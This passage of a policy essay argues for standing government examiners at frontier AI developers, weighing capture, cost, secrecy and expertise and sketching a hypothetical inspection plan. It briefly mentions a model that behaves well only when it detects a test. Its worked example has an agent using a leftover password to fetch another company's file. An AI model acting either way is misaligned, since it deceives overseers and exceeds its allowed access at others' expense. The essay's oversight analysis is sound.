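| | NRC resident inspectors | ARI's proposed examiners | Evaluators at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The NRC | The federal government, perhaps with private firms later | METR and Accenture |
| Basis for access | Law | Law | Anthropic's consent |
| After a bad finding | The NRC can order changes or a shutdown | The government can impose penalties, or halt work for 72 hours and ask a court for longer | Evaluators can report it, and Anthropic decides what to do |

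The last column would change if Congress adopted Amodei's proposal. Until then, the difference in the second row matters most, because a company can withdraw its consent when it has the most to hide.

Other companies have made looser promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement with the White House in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the agreement's message as "police yourselves". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors who visit under contract may be useful, but they aren't standing examiners.

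### Objections to standing examiners

#### Capture

Examiners who spend years with a company may come to share its point of view. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center alongside some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to decline the audit. He also thinks METR has too few people, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

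The point about authority is the strongest, and neither better manners nor stricter disclosure would answer it. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects evaluators to become more willing to challenge developers once the government requires their presence. That seems right, though he acknowledges that social capture would remain a problem. ARI would rotate examiners, restrict their movement into jobs at the companies they examine, and pass private examiners' fees through a fund that the regulator controls. But rotation brings in examiners who know less about the company. At Davis-Besse, two successive resident inspectors had not previously qualified as reactor operations inspectors.

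Letting developers choose their own evaluators can also lead to capture. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder reports that the company also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient one. Assignment is the important part, and developers' current voluntary arrangements don't include it.

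#### Cost

Assigning a team of 20 examiners to each of five developers would cost $50 million a year if each examiner cost $500,000. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, which averages at least $400 million a year between them. That money isn't for a single team, but it suggests the industry could afford a public team.

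Who pays for an evaluation matters more than how much they pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, and thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The NRC is one example of how such funding can work. In 2004, it got about 87% of its budget from fees on the companies and other users it regulates, but no plant owner could stop paying an inspector it disliked.

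#### Secrecy

Standing examiners see material that the public can't. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this sensitive material and publish their reasoned conclusions. This is better than relying on the company's own reports, where Amodei admits "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

However, Anthropic keeps some of that choice. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. When it does, the public version should state whether the redacted findings would change the conclusion.

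Examiners also add to the number of insiders. At the earlier invented risk of 1 in 1,000 per person per year, giving 20 examiners access to the model weights, in addition to 50 employees, would raise the yearly chance of a breach from about 5% to 7%. Most examiners don't need that access, because they can read logs and run tests on the company's machines without being able to copy the model.

#### Expertise

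Inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the evidence and didn't understand it. AI examiners could make the same mistake, particularly with a model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test. Leicht thinks the US government lacks the people for this work, and that outside evaluators have the skills and the developers' trust. He also considers third parties less intrusive than government officials. But he admits that there are few such evaluators, and that METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job.

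The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) instead argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. It also warns that a government testing requirement is only as strong as the tester's capacity. Under the OpenAI proposal it reviewed, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

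The two views are compatible. The government could hold the legal right of access and make the decisions, while hiring outside specialists for particular tests. It would need enough experts of its own to know when a contractor was wrong.

### An inspection plan for a developer with good figures

A hypothetical developer reported no agent incidents all year. Its agent monitor had no outage longer than an hour, and the developer stopped all four staged thefts. Its reviewers caught 92% of planted errors, and it scored 95% in emergency drills. All of these results are Green under the trial thresholds proposed earlier and the NRC's threshold for drills.

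The overseer assigns 4,000 hours a year to this developer, about twice what a two-reactor site received before the NRC's cuts. The extra time is reasonable because nearly all the AI figures are only partial indicators. Two standing examiners work most of these hours, and visiting specialists work the rest.

| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Recalculate reported figures from the original logs | 400 |
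| Reread alerts that staff dismissed | 800 |
| Run unannounced tests | 600 |
| Hold one exercise with outside organizations | 300 |
| Follow decisions about training, internal use and release | 1,000 |
| Interview employees in confidence | 400 |
| Pursue anything the examiners find odd | 500 |

The dismissed alerts get a large share because both Davis-Besse and the Hugging Face break-in involved signs that people saw and misread. Suppose staff dismiss 3,000 alerts a quarter, and the examiners reread 300 at random, spending 40 minutes on each. If staff wrongly dismissed 30 of the 3,000, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of those. If they wrongly dismissed only three, the chance falls to about 27%. The examiners should therefore also read every dismissed alert in which an agent reached an outside system.

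In the second quarter, the examiner finds an alert that the engineer on duty had closed as a configuration fault. An agent had used a leftover password to fetch a file from another company. The examiner isn't sure what this means. Under the plan, any such observation goes within a day to a specialist who covers all the developers. The specialist has seen the same pattern elsewhere, and a search of older alerts finds six more cases.

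The developer should have reported seven incidents instead of none. The overseer records a White finding, which moves the developer out of the top column even though its indicators are still Green. Examiners then check why staff misread the alerts and whether the monitor missed others. The developer pays no fine because nobody concealed anything. The overseer would treat the case differently if the next review showed that staff had been told to close such alerts quickly.

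If the examiners instead find nothing all year, the overseer should test them before cutting their hours. A few people at the developer could help the overseer plant ten problems in the records, such as an incident that staff closed too soon or a figure that doesn't match its log. If the examiners find nine, their clean report is good evidence. If they find only three, the report is weak evidence, and the overseer should keep their hours and change how they work.
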